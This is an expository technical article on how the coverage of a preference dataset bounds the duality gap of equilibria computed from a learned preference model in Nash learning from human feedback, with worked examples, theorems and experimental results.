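# Data coverage for equilibria computed from a learned preference model

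## What game does a preference model define, and when is an equilibrium approximately right?

To train language models further, developers collect many thousands of comparisons, in each of which a person or another model marks the better of two answers to a prompt. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, turns these comparisons into a score for each answer and trains the language model to score highly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) introduced a variant of the same name that uses no score. It treats the comparisons as payoffs in a two-player game and trains the model towards an equilibrium of that game.

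The payoffs come from a model fitted to a finite set of comparisons, so training finds an equilibrium of an estimated game. It may also be close to an equilibrium of the game that people's real preferences define, but that depends heavily on which pairs of answers were compared. In the theory of data coverage, researchers try to work out which pairs the comparisons must include for the two to be close.

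### From comparisons to win rates

A policy gives, for each prompt, a probability distribution over responses, which are the possible answers to that prompt. A language model is a policy because it samples its answers. Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two responses a and b, and a label for the winner. Annotators disagree, so we learn a probability. P*(a beats b) is the true probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a to b on the given prompt, and P-hat is an estimate of it. For every pair, P*(a beats b) + P*(b beats a) = 1.

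Most work in the field assumes more than this. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each response a scalar reward r and sets

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

The win probability depends only on the difference in rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of log 4 (about 1.39) gives 80%. The assumption is convenient because the best policy is to give the response with the highest reward. But the assumption also rules out cycles. If a beats b and b beats c, each more than half the time, then r(a) > r(b) > r(c), so a must also beat c more than half the time. The first two win rates determine the third, because the odds multiply along the chain. If a beats b 80% of the time and b beats c 70% of the time, a must beat c about 90% of the time.

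A population's preferences may not fit any reward function, even when each person's preferences are consistent. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give an example with three annotators who rank three responses as c > a > b, b > c > a, and a > b > c. Two-thirds of them prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c, and two-thirds prefer c to a. No reward function can reproduce this cycle. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts 50% for every pair, which loses all three majorities.

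Nash learning from human feedback fits a general preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that the first response beats the second. The only constraint is that this probability and the probability of the reverse outcome add up to one. There is some evidence that a general model fits better in practice. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compares a general model with a Bradley-Terry model, both trained from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the same data. On the reasoning part of a standard benchmark, the general model picked the right answer 94.8% of the time, against 87.8% for Bradley-Terry, and the two were close on everything else. The gap may arise because a model that reads two answers side by side can more easily spot the wrong one, so it isn't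 evidence of cyclic preferences.

For a cycle with less symmetry, take three responses to a single prompt, with these probabilities that the row response beats the column response:

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **b** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **c** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

So a usually beats b, b usually beats c, and c usually beats a.

Munos and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model, fitted with unlimited data, reproduces each response's average win rate against the policy that supplied the responses. If that policy samples all three responses equally often, the averages are 56.7% for a and 46.7% for each of the others. The response a gets the top reward, so a reward-maximising policy always answers a, although c beats it 60% of the time. Now suppose the annotators' preferences stay the same, but the comparisons come from a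 policy that answers c 60% of the time and a and b 20% each. The averages become 50% for a, 56% for b and 48% for c. The top reward now goes to b, which loses to a 80% of the time.

According to Munos and colleagues, an advantage of the general model is that it estimates each pair separately, so with unlimited data it recovers P* whatever the sampling policy. But their argument holds only for pairs the sampling policy can produce, and they grant that with finite data the quality of the estimate for a pair depends on how much data there is near it, which is why coverage matters.

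### The game and its equilibrium

It helps to re-centre the probabilities at zero. The preference margin is

M(a, b) = 2P(a beats b) − 1,

which runs from −1 (a always loses) to 1 (a always wins). The table above becomes:

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| **b** | −0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **c** | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |

Swapping the two responses flips the sign. This property is called skew symmetry, and a good deal of what follows rests on it.

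In the preference game, two players each pick a response. The first player scores the margin of its response over the second's, and the second loses the same amount. A player may also pick at random by sampling from a policy, and M(π, π′) is the average margin of policy π over policy π′ across prompts and sampled responses. An equilibrium policy is one that no other policy beats more than half the time. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) called it the von Neumann winner in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*. They were working on search engines and recommender systems, where a user's choice between two options is more reliable than an absolute rating and often no single option beats all the others.

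An equilibrium policy always exists. A policy has margin zero against itself, so either player can bring the payoff to zero by copying the other's policy. The most the first player can guarantee is therefore at most zero, and the least to which the second player can hold the first is at least zero. These two values are equal by von Neumann's minimax theorem, so both are zero. Some policy therefore guarantees at least zero against every opponent, which makes it an equilibrium policy.

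For the cycle above, write w(a), w(b) and w(c) for the equilibrium probabilities. All three responses turn out to be in use, and then the policy has to break even against each of them:

- against a: −0.6 w(b) + 0.2 w(c) = 0, so w(c) = 3 w(b);
- against b: 0.6 w(a) − 0.4 w(c) = 0, so w(a) = 2 w(b);
- against c: −0.2 w(a) + 0.4 w(b) = 0, which gives w(a) = 2 w(b) again.

The probabilities must sum to one, so the equilibrium policy chooses a with probability 1/3, b with probability 1/6 and c with probability 1/2. It chooses c most often even though c did worse on average than a. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, and a's margin over b is the largest of the three.

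If a single response beats all the others, always giving it is the unique equilibrium. Under Bradley-Terry, that response has the highest reward (barring ties), so the equilibrium also maximizes average reward. This can fail when the choice of policies is restricted, even if Bradley-Terry holds exactly. Munos and colleagues construct a case where the allowed policies must give one response twice the probability of another. The allowed policy with the highest average reward then loses, 49 to 50, to one with a lower average reward.

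### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Training never lands exactly on the equilibrium, so there has to be a measure of how far off a policy is. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the duality gap:

Gap(π) = (largest M(π′, π) over all π′) − (smallest M(π, π′) over all π′).

The first term is the best margin any policy achieves against π, and the second is the worst margin that π suffers. By skew symmetry M(π, π′) = −M(π′, π), so the smallest value of one is minus the largest value of the other, and

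Gap(π) = 2 × (largest M(π′, π) over all π′).

The gap is just twice the margin of the most dangerous opponent. It is zero exactly when π is an equilibrium policy.

If a policy has a gap of 0.2, its best opponent has a margin of 0.1 and wins 55% of the time, since a win rate is (1 + margin)/2. In the cycle above, a policy that answers a, b and c with probabilities 2/3, 1/12 and 1/4 has this gap, and its best opponent always answers c. Always answering a is worse, with a gap of 0.4 and a best opponent that wins 60% of the time.

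Papers scale the gap differently. Ye and colleagues use probabilities instead of margins as payoffs, which halves the gap, so a policy with a gap of 0.2 here would have a gap of 0.1 in their paper. Dudík and colleagues would call it a 0.1-approximate von Neumann winner, because they report the worst margin without doubling it. The gap is also an average over prompts, so a policy with a gap of 0.2 might lose 55% of the time on every prompt, or it might break even on nine prompts out of ten and lose every comparison on the tenth.

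The value of a game is the payoff when both sides play the equilibrium. It is worth estimating in most games, but it is a poor standard here because it is zero for every skew-symmetric payoff table. Even a completely wrong table of this kind gives the correct value, so a correct value is no evidence that the computed equilibrium is right.

The other is the equilibrium policy itself, response by response, which is stricter than necessary. Suppose a prompt has two responses, a beats b 51% of the time, and the estimate comes out at 49%. The true equilibrium always answers a and the estimated one always answers b, so the two distributions don't overlap at all. Yet an opponent can beat the estimated policy only 51% of the time, a gap of 0.04. With exact ties, there may also be more than one equilibrium. Closeness to an equilibrium is still sufficient for a small gap. If the probabilities in π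 differ from those of an equilibrium policy by a total of d on each prompt, the gap of π is at most 2d. From here on, an estimated equilibrium counts as approximately right if its duality gap under the true preferences P* is small.

### The plug-in procedure

The obvious way to find such a policy is to estimate the preferences and then solve the estimated game as though it were the real one. The result is called the plug-in equilibrium.

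The first stage is ordinary supervised learning. Zeng and colleagues use maximum likelihood, which picks the P-hat that gives the recorded winners the highest probability. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) uses least squares, which picks the payoff function with the smallest total squared distance from the recorded outcomes. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the average outcome for a pair is its margin, so with unlimited data both methods converge to the same answer for every pair in the data. Both also assume realisability, meaning that the class of models being fitted contains the true one.

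When there are only a few responses, the second stage is a linear program. Its variables are the policy's probabilities, which must be non-negative and sum to one, and a number v. The program maximizes v, subject to the policy's estimated margin against every response being at least v. The maximum is always zero, and the probabilities that reach it are the plug-in equilibrium.

No one can write down that program for all the paragraphs a language model might produce, so in practice the second stage is self-play. In fictitious play, the oldest form, each round adds a policy that does best against the average of all the earlier ones, and that average converges to an equilibrium. Keeping dozens of copies of a large language model takes a lot of storage, but in many such schemes the latest policy alone circles the equilibrium without converging. Munos and colleagues built an algorithm, Nash-MD,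 whose latest policy converges to the equilibrium of a modified game, which penalises each player for moving away from a fixed reference policy, usually the model that training started from. In each round, Nash-MD plays against a blend of the current policy and that reference.

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" tested Nash-MD on text summarisation in a tournament of fourteen policies, with the large language model PaLM 2 as judge. One version of Nash-MD beat all thirteen other policies, including a conventional reward-trained model, against which it won 59.8% of the time. The paper cautions that the methods were not tuned for a fair comparison. The tournament also included only policies that had been trained, whereas a duality gap depends on the strongest opponent among *all* policies. A tournament can therefore show that the gap is large, but not that it is small.

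A solver's convergence shows that the gap is small under P-hat, but the gap that matters is the one under P*. Ye and colleagues expect that the plug-in procedure will not make that gap small. A finite dataset is unlikely to give an accurate estimate for every pair of responses, and optimising hard against P-hat pushes the policy toward pairs on which P-hat is wrong in the policy's favour.

### What the data distribution has to do with it

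The prompts and compared pairs are drawn from the data distribution, μ. The responses typically come from the model that training starts from or from a stronger commercial model. Fitting P-hat makes its squared error small *on average under μ*. This does not directly guarantee a small error under any other distribution, and the equilibrium calculation may depend on pairs that μ rarely produces.

The coverage coefficient puts a number on the danger. Let ν be some other distribution over prompts and pairs, one whose accuracy matters for the equilibrium. The basic coefficient is a density ratio:

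C(ν) = the largest value of ν(x, a, b) / μ(x, a, b) over all prompts x and pairs a, b.

Since ν is at most C(ν) times as large as μ everywhere, the average squared error under ν is at most C(ν) times the average under μ. A coefficient of 1 means the two distributions are the same, and the coefficient is infinite if ν contains a pair that μ never produces.

In the cycle example, suppose both responses in each comparison are drawn independently from a reference policy that answers a 60% of the time, b 30% and c 10%. A comparison then pits b against c, in either order, with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.06. If ν contains only comparisons of b with c, also in either order, its coefficient is 1/0.06, or about 17. An average squared error of 0.001 under μ, though small, allows a squared error of about 0.017 on b against c, so the estimated margin could be off by 0.13 when the true margin is 0.4.

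Another version, for single policies, compares the probabilities that a policy and the reference policy give to each response. In this example, the equilibrium policy answers c half the time and the reference policy a tenth of the time, so the ratio is 5. The ratio for a and b is about 0.56. Huang and colleagues average the ratio over the policy's own responses instead of taking the largest, which gives about 2.8 here. They prove that a modest average for the equilibrium policy is not enough.

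## How do errors in the learned preference model change the equilibrium?

Coverage matters because P-hat is more accurate on some pairs than on others. If it were equally accurate on all pairs, the plug-in procedure would need no further justification, as a short proof shows. Let M* be the true margins, M̂ the estimated margins, and π̂ the plug-in equilibrium, and suppose that every estimated margin is within e of the true one.

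- Since π̂ is an equilibrium of the estimated game, no response b has a positive margin over it there, so M̂(b, π̂) ≤ 0.
- M*(b, π̂) is an average of single margins, each within e of its estimate, so M*(b, π̂) ≤ M̂(b, π̂) + e ≤ e.
- The duality gap is twice the margin of the best opponent, so Gap(π̂) ≤ 2e.

If every win probability is accurate to within 3 percentage points, every margin is accurate to within 0.06. The gap is then at most 0.12, and no opponent beats the plug-in equilibrium more than 53% of the time.

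Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) prove a more general version of this for games whose payoffs are estimated by simulation. In *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, they show that at an equilibrium of the estimated game, with any number of players, no player can gain more than 2e in the true game by switching strategy. The bound counts e twice, once for the error in the player's payoff at the equilibrium and once for the error in the payoff after switching. In the preference game, a policy's margin against itself is zero whatever the estimates are, so the equilibrium payoff has no error and an opponent gains at most e. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) shows that if the solver finds only an approximate equilibrium, the gain still available from switching strategy in the estimated game is added to the bound. For preferences,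 a policy with gap g under M̂ has a true gap of at most g + 2e.

The factor of 2 cannot be improved. If a truly beats b by a margin of e and the model has learned a tie, then always answering b is an equilibrium of the learned game, and its true gap is 2e.

Accuracy on every pair takes many comparisons, though. A prompt with 100 possible responses has 4,950 pairs. Suppose we estimate each pair separately by counting wins and want every margin to be within 0.1 of its true value, with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, then requires about 2,400 comparisons of each pair, or 12 million for a single prompt.

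### The gap is stable, but the policy is not

A small error in the margins can change the policy completely, as in the earlier example where a 51% win rate was estimated at 49%. If a truly beats b by s and the estimate is −s, the error and the gap are both 2s. As s shrinks, both go to zero, but the true and plug-in equilibria stay as different as two policies can be.

The equilibrium can jump in the same way when preferences form a cycle. In the three-response cycle from the previous section, a beats b by 0.6, b beats c by 0.4 and c beats a by 0.2, and the equilibrium policy gives a, b and c with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Suppose the first two margins in P-hat are correct, but c's estimated margin over a is only 0.01. The plug-in equilibrium policy then gives a 40% of the time, b 1% and c 59%. If the estimate is −0.01 instead, a appears to beat both b and c, and the policy always gives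 a. A change of one percentage point in the estimated win probability therefore takes c from the most common answer to one the policy never gives. The true gap is 0.15 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, where the bound of 2e is 0.42.

*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* shows that every exact equilibrium of a game is an approximate equilibrium of any uniformly accurate estimate of it. So if the learned preference model is uniformly accurate, the correct policy is still an approximate equilibrium of the learned game, even when the model's errors change the exact equilibrium.

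Applied to preferences, this 2019 result means that the true equilibrium policy has a gap of at most 2e under M̂. It is one of many near-equilibria of the learned game, and P̂ gives no way to distinguish it from the others. Two training runs can therefore end in very different policies even if both are near equilibrium. However, Zhang and colleagues show that adding a penalty for leaving the reference policy gives the game a single equilibrium, which moves only slightly when the payoffs change.

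### From average error to the error on a pair of policies

Training makes the squared error small on average over the data distribution, but individual margins can still be inaccurate. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in *REBEL*, which trains a language model by regression on differences in reward. Earlier analyses of such methods assumed that the regression is accurate everywhere, which Gao and colleagues call "an extremely strong condition", far beyond what ordinary supervised learning can guarantee. They add that when the average error is small, the errors are almost certainly not small at every point. The training loss weights each pair by how often it occurs, so a pair that makes up one comparison in 5,000 can have a squared error 5,000 times the average.

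Testing the model on held-out comparisons doesn't reveal the problem, because they come from the same distribution as the training data. Wang, Cao and Tang (2026), in *Rank Without an Oracle*, give an example for games in general. Two players each take some rare action with probability p, independently, and the payoff model is wrong by c only when both take it. The expected squared error on recorded play is c²p². If one player switches to always taking the action, the error becomes c²p, which is 1/p times as large. With p = 0.01 and c = 0.5, the error is 0.000025 on recorded play, 0.0025 after one player switches, and 0.25 if both do. At p = 0, no reweighting of the records can recover the missing payoff. Wang and colleagues also compared rules for choosing between payoff models in two families of simulated games. A rule that also scored the models on one player's deviations left players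 with less to gain by deviating, on average, than a rule based on ordinary held-out error, although it did worse in some games.

A change of measure is a step from one distribution to another. Fix a prompt, and suppose both responses in each comparison come independently from the reference policy πref. Let the average error ε be the square root of the average squared error in the margin over such pairs. Let π and π′ be any two policies.

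1. The error in M̂(π, π′) is at most the average of |M̂(a, b) − M*(a, b)| when a comes from π and b from π′.
2. That average equals an average over reference pairs in which each pair has the weight π(a)/πref(a) × π′(b)/πref(b).
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The root-mean-square of the error is ε. Because a and b are independent, the mean square of the weight splits into a factor for each policy.

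The factor for π is the averaged coverage coefficient from the previous section,

C(π) = the sum over responses a of π(a)² / πref(a),

and the result is

|M̂(π, π′) − M*(π, π′)| ≤ ε × √(C(π) × C(π′)).

If the two responses in a comparison depend on each other, the weight no longer factors into one term for each response, so the bound must use a ratio for whole pairs.

For the plug-in equilibrium, let b be the response that does best against it. M̂(b, π̂) is at most zero, as before, so

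Gap(π̂) ≤ 2ε × √(C(b) × C(π̂)),

where C(b) = 1/πref(b) is the coefficient of the policy that always answers b.

In the cycle, with the same reference policy as before (60% a, 30% b and 10% c), an average squared error of 0.001, or an ε of about 0.032, allows an error of 0.13 in b's margin over c. If that margin is 0.27 under P-hat instead of 0.4, the plug-in equilibrium answers a 25% of the time, b 19% and c 56%. Its best opponent always answers b and wins about 54% of the time, so the true gap is 0.145. The coefficients are 3.3 for b and 3.4 for π̂, which gives a bound of 0.21, compared with 0.26 from the uniform bound with e = 0.13.

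### Why the learned policy's own coverage matters

That calculation used C(π̂), which nobody can compute before training because π̂ depends on P-hat. Errors in P-hat also tend to be harmful on the responses π̂ produces, because optimisation shifts π̂ towards responses that P-hat overrates.

Suppose response a truly beats each of 50 rare responses 70% of the time, and the data contain only three comparisons of a with each. A rare response wins at least two of its three comparisons with probability 0.216. If P-hat equals the raw frequencies, about eleven of the 50 will appear to beat a. Always answering a is then no longer an equilibrium of the learned game, and the solver moves probability to responses that won by luck.

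The analyst can't know in advance what π̂ will be or which response will do best against it, so this argument has to assume that the data cover every policy. Write C_all for the largest coefficient of any policy. The policy with this coefficient always gives the response that is rarest under the reference policy, so C_all is one divided by that response's probability under the reference policy. In the cycle, C_all is 10, so before training the analyst can guarantee only that the gap is at most 2 × 0.032 × 10, or about 0.63, while the actual gap is 0.145.

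Collecting new data during training can remove this problem. In each round of REBEL, one response in every pair comes from the current policy, so the training distribution always covers that policy. Gao and colleagues can therefore prove a bound for rewards in which the only coverage coefficient is for the policy they compare against. If the responses come from another distribution, the bound also has a coefficient for the learned policies. A fixed preference dataset doesn't include new samples from the current policy. Pessimism can also remove the learned policy from the bound, by judging each policy by the worst preference model still consistent with the data.

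### Best-of-Nash and its guarantee

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, turn the all-policy argument into a theorem about a usable algorithm, and prove a lower bound that matches it up to a constant. Their method leaves the language model's weights alone. For each prompt, Best-of-Nash

1. samples N candidate responses from the reference policy;
2. asks P-hat for the win probability of every pair of candidates;
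3. solves the linear program for the equilibrium of that N-by-N table;
4. answers with a response sampled from the equilibrium.

The name plays on Best-of-N, a common method that also samples N candidates but returns the one with the highest reward-model score.

Hosseini and colleagues measure both the error and the gap in win probabilities. Each is half its value in margins, so the constants in their theorems are the same on either scale. With ε now the average error in win probability, they prove that

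Gap(π̂) ≤ 3 × ε × C_all, provided that N ≥ 4 × log(2/ε) × C_all.

Most of the proof is the change of measure above, which gives the bound of 2ε × C_all when the solver has access to every possible response. Best-of-Nash has only N responses, and its strongest opponent may not be among them. The proof approximates that opponent by rejection sampling, which goes through the candidates and accepts each with a probability chosen to reproduce a target distribution. When N is large enough, this rarely fails, and the failures add at most another ε × C_all to the bound. Solving the linear program inexactly adds twice the solution's error.

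The time to solve the program grows as N^3.5, so Hosseini and colleagues give a second algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent. It starts with equal weights on the candidates. In each round, it multiplies each candidate's weight by a factor that grows with the candidate's estimated win rate against the current mixture, and it then averages the mixtures from all rounds. The algorithm's guarantee is slightly weaker, at 5 × ε × C_all. Both algorithms query P-hat about N² times.

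A bound in terms of C_uni can mean different things in different papers. Hosseini and colleagues call C_all "universal coverage" and write it C_uni. Zhang and colleagues use C_uni for unilateral coverage, a much weaker requirement that concerns only pairs with the equilibrium policy on one side.

For real language models, C_all is so large that the guarantee is empty. If each token (a word or piece of a word) of a 100-token answer has probability one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so C_all is at least 10³⁰. The condition on N is also hard to meet. With 64 candidates and an average error of 0.1, it holds only when C_all is about 5 or less, so the prompt can have at most five possible responses. The theorem is more useful as an account of how error and coverage combine than as a guarantee for any system in use.

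### A lower bound from two possible worlds

Hosseini and colleagues show that a better algorithm using the same P-hat could improve only the constant. They prove this by constructing two sets of true preferences that are equally compatible with P-hat and its average error but require different answers.

There are K responses, and the reference policy gives each one probability 1/K, so C_all = K. Let δ = ε × K / (2√2). According to P-hat, response 1 beats every other response with probability 1/2 + δ, and all the others tie with one another. The true preferences differ from P-hat only in how response 1 compares with response 2. Response 1 beats response 2 with probability 1/2 + 3δ in world A and 1/2 − δ in world B, so response 2 is the stronger of the two in world B.

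Take K = 100 and an average error of 0.004. Then δ is 0.141, and the win probabilities are as follows.

| | Response 1 against 2 | Response 1 against any of 3–100 | Any two of 2–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P-hat** | 64% | 64% | 50% |
| **World A** | 92% | 64% | 50% |
| **World B** | 36% | 64% | 50% |

In either world, P-hat is off by 28.3 percentage points for one pair and exactly right for the rest. Two random draws produce that pair, in either order, with probability 2/100² = 1/5,000. The average squared error is therefore 0.283²/5,000 = 0.000016, and its square root is 0.004, as required.

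Let p be the probability that an algorithm gives response 1. In world A, response 1 is a strong opponent whenever the algorithm fails to give it, and the gap is at least 2(1 − p)δ. In world B, response 2 punishes the algorithm for giving response 1, and the gap is at least 2pδ. The algorithm sees the same P-hat in both worlds, so it has to use the same p. Its best choice is p = 1/2, which leaves a gap of at least δ in the worse world. In general,

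Gap ≥ ε × C_all / (2√2),

and in this example the gap is at least 0.14 in win probabilities, or 0.28 in the margins used elsewhere. Some opponent then wins 57% of the time, although the average error is less than half a percentage point. The plug-in equilibrium always gives response 1, so in world B it does worse still and loses to response 2 64% of the time.

The construction holds for average errors up to √2/(3K), about 0.0047 here. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 8.5. With these numbers, the upper bound is 1.2, which exceeds the largest possible gap on this scale. "Matching" therefore refers to how the two bounds grow with ε and C_all.

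Hosseini and colleagues also take the result as evidence that coverage of *all* policies is the relevant quantity for general preferences. The construction doesn't quite establish that. All its responses are equally likely, so the best response has the same coefficient, 100, as every other single response. Separating all-policy coverage from weaker conditions would require an example in which the equilibrium policy is well covered and others are not.

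### Why scalar rewards are more forgiving

The dependence on coverage is milder with scalar rewards. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study the same kind of problem when the imperfect model gives each response a score. They measure how far an algorithm's true average reward falls short of that of some good policy π*, and let ε be the average error of the scores under the reference policy. Every algorithm's worst-case shortfall is at least ¼ × ε × √C(π*), and they give a pessimistic algorithm whose shortfall is within a constant factor of this. Ordinary Best-of-N doesn't reach that rate, because a larger N produces better candidates but also more rare responses with badly overestimated scores. Even with the best N, its worst-case shortfall shrinks only as ε^(2/3).

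The square root comes from the change of measure. A reward error depends on one response, so the argument changes measure for one policy and gains one factor of √C. A preference error depends on a pair of responses, so the argument gains two such factors, which multiply to C. With 100 equally likely responses, a particular response comes up once in 100 draws on average, so if the root-mean-square error is 0.004, the error on that response can be as large as 0.04. A particular pair comes up about once in 5,000 comparisons, so with the same root-mean-square error, the error on that pair can be as large as 0.28.

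Other comparisons would help if preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model. Response 1 beats response 3, and responses 2 and 3 tie, so response 1 would have to beat response 2 by the same margin as it beats response 3, which would rule out both worlds. A general preference model allows both worlds because one pair's win probability need not depend on any other's.

The difference also affects how much data is needed. Gao and colleagues note that in standard linear regression, the average squared error is inversely proportional to the number of examples. With n comparisons, the gap for preferences then scales as C_all/√n, so if coverage is ten times worse, the same guarantee requires a hundred times as many comparisons. For rewards, the shortfall scales as √(C(π*)/n), so ten times as many are enough.

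### What the experiments measured

Hosseini and colleagues tested both algorithms on 100 prompts from each of three datasets: TLDR (summaries of Reddit posts), HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) and UltraFeedback (following instructions). The reference policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model without preference training, and P-hat was a preference model of the same size. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared each response with a reference answer from the dataset. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and a disagreement counted as a draw. The win rates below are for 64 candidates and count a draw as half a win.

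| | TLDR | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference policy** | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| **Best-of-Nash** | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| **Nash Mirror Descent** | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |

The gains over the reference policy are large, and on TLDR the model performs nearly as well as a version fine-tuned on preference data. A preference model one-twentieth the size gave similar results on TLDR.

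Most of the gain seems to come from choosing among 64 candidates with a decent preference model. Hosseini and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which returns the candidate with the highest average win rate against the others according to P-hat. It scored 72.5%, 67.9% and 45.7%, between 1 and 3 points below Best-of-Nash. With 100 prompts, the standard error of a win rate can be almost 5 points, so these differences are weak evidence even though the prompts were the same. Hosseini and colleagues explain the similar scores by noting that in 73.8% of the sets of 64 candidates, one candidate beat every other according to P-hat. The equilibrium and the simpler rule select the same response in those sets, so they can differ only in the remaining quarter.

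Two further comparisons favour Best-of-Nash. On HelpSteer2, Hosseini and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model from the same 4-billion-parameter base on the same comparisons. With 128 candidates, Best-of-N under the reward model won 64% of the time and Best-of-Nash under the preference model won 68%, against 47% for a random candidate. They also fine-tuned a much smaller model with Nash-MD, the training algorithm of Munos and colleagues. This raised its win rate from 34.2% to 41.5%, while Best-of-Nash reached 50.5% without any fine-tuning. The fine-tuning made only one pass over the data, so the result is weak evidence of what Nash-MD could achieve with more training.

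Like the Nash-MD tournament, these comparisons with one set of reference answers can show that the duality gap is large, but not that it is small. On UltraFeedback, the reference answers beat the original model 76.1% of the time, a margin of 0.52, so by the judge's preferences the original model's gap on those prompts was at least 1.04 out of a possible 2. The same calculation gives a gap of at least 0.05 for Best-of-Nash. On TLDR and HelpSteer2, Best-of-Nash wins more than half of its comparisons, so the results give no lower bound above zero for its gap.

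## Why is it not enough for the data to cover the equilibrium policy?

All-policy coverage is infeasible for language models, but covering a single policy is far easier. With scalar rewards, single-policy coverage is enough, because a pessimistic method needs the data to cover only the policy it has to match. It is not enough in preference games, as an example with three responses shows.

### What pessimism achieves with scalar rewards

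In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues prove the scalar result for preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Their method, χPO, is a one-line change to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In effect, χPO estimates the rewards and then picks the policy π with the highest value of

(estimated reward of π) − β × C(π),

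where C(π) is the averaged coverage coefficient and β sets the strength of the penalty. (χPO also has a second, milder penalty, which the argument below leaves out.)

Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the estimated difference in reward between two responses from the reference policy. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so we measure every policy's reward relative to that of the reference policy. A change of measure like the one in the previous section shows that the estimated reward of a policy π is off by at most ε√C(π). Let π̂ be the learned policy and π* any policy that it has to match.

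1. The estimate for π* is too low by at most ε√C(π*).
2. After the penalties, π̂ scores at least as high as π*.
3. The estimate for π̂ is too high by at most ε√C(π̂).

Together these give

shortfall of π̂ ≤ ε√C(π*) + β C(π*) + [ε√C(π̂) − β C(π̂)].

As coverage of π̂ worsens, the penalty grows faster than the error, so the bracket never exceeds ε²/(4β). The bound therefore does not depend on how well the data cover the learned policy. With the best choice of β, the shortfall is at most 2ε√C(π*), which is 0.14 when ε = 0.05 and C(π*) = 2.

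Huang and colleagues give an example in which the data contain no information about the best response. Half of the reference policy's answers are a safe response with reward 1/2. Two rare responses have rewards 1 and 0, and the comparisons may well include neither, in which case no method can tell which of them has reward 1. But always giving the safe response still earns 1/2, whatever rewards the other two have.

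The penalty also seems to matter in practice, though this evidence comes from one small model on one task. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and measured how often its summaries beat a baseline. At a common setting for DPO (β = 0.05 and one pass over the data), χPO and DPO won about equally often, at 56.5% and 55.8%. With β ten times smaller, DPO won 14.7% of the time after one pass and 0.5% after four, while χPO stayed between 50% and 53%. DPO also penalises departures from the reference policy, but its penalty grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio.

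Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, reach a similar guarantee by training against unfavourable reward functions that still fit the data. Their method competes with the best policy the data cover, and the comparisons need not come from the reference policy. They also show how methods with too little pessimism can fail. Suppose the data cover a good response well but contain only one comparison with a poor one. If the rewards differ by 1, the poor response wins that comparison 27% of the time. For a dataset of any size, Rashidinejad and Tian construct a case of this kind, with rewards between 0 and 1, in which DPO and several related methods have at least about a 10% chance of falling more than 0.15 short of the best available policy. These methods include χPO with β up to 1/3, but this doesn't contradict the guarantee for χPO, which assumes that the comparisons come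 from the reference policy.

### Two worlds with the same data

The following example is an illustration. A prompt has three possible responses, and the reference policy gives a and b half the time each and never gives c. The data therefore compare only a and b, which tie. The true preferences are one of these:

| | a beats b | a beats c | b beats c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **World 1** | 50% | 75% | 0% |
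| **World 2** | 50% | 0% | 75% |

In world 1, nothing beats a, so always answering a is an equilibrium policy. The same holds for b in world 2. The reference policy answers a half the time and b half the time, so each world has an equilibrium policy with a coverage ratio of 2. But in both worlds the labels compare only a and b, and each is preferred with probability 1/2, so collecting more labels provides no information about c.

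Suppose an algorithm outputs a policy that gives the three responses probabilities p(a), p(b) and p(c). The policy's duality gap is at least twice any opponent's margin over it.

- In world 1, the opponent that always answers a has a margin of 0.5 p(c), and the opponent that always answers c has a margin of p(b) − 0.5 p(a). The gap is therefore at least p(c), and also at least 2p(b) − p(a).
- In world 2, a and b swap roles. The gap is at least p(c), and also at least 2p(a) − p(b).

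The average of 2p(b) − p(a) and 2p(a) − p(b) is (p(a) + p(b))/2, which equals (1 − p(c))/2, so the gap is at least (1 − p(c))/2 in one of the two worlds. The gap is also at least p(c) in both worlds. If p(c) is 1/3 or more, the bound p(c) is at least 1/3, and if p(c) is smaller, the bound (1 − p(c))/2 is more than 1/3. **Every output therefore has a gap of at least 1/3 in one of the worlds.** The output that minimizes the larger of the two gaps gives each response a third of the time, and its strongest opponent beats it 58% of the time in either world.

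Randomising over outputs doesn't help, because the gap of an averaged policy is at most the average of the gaps. The expected gap is therefore still at least 1/3 in one of the worlds.

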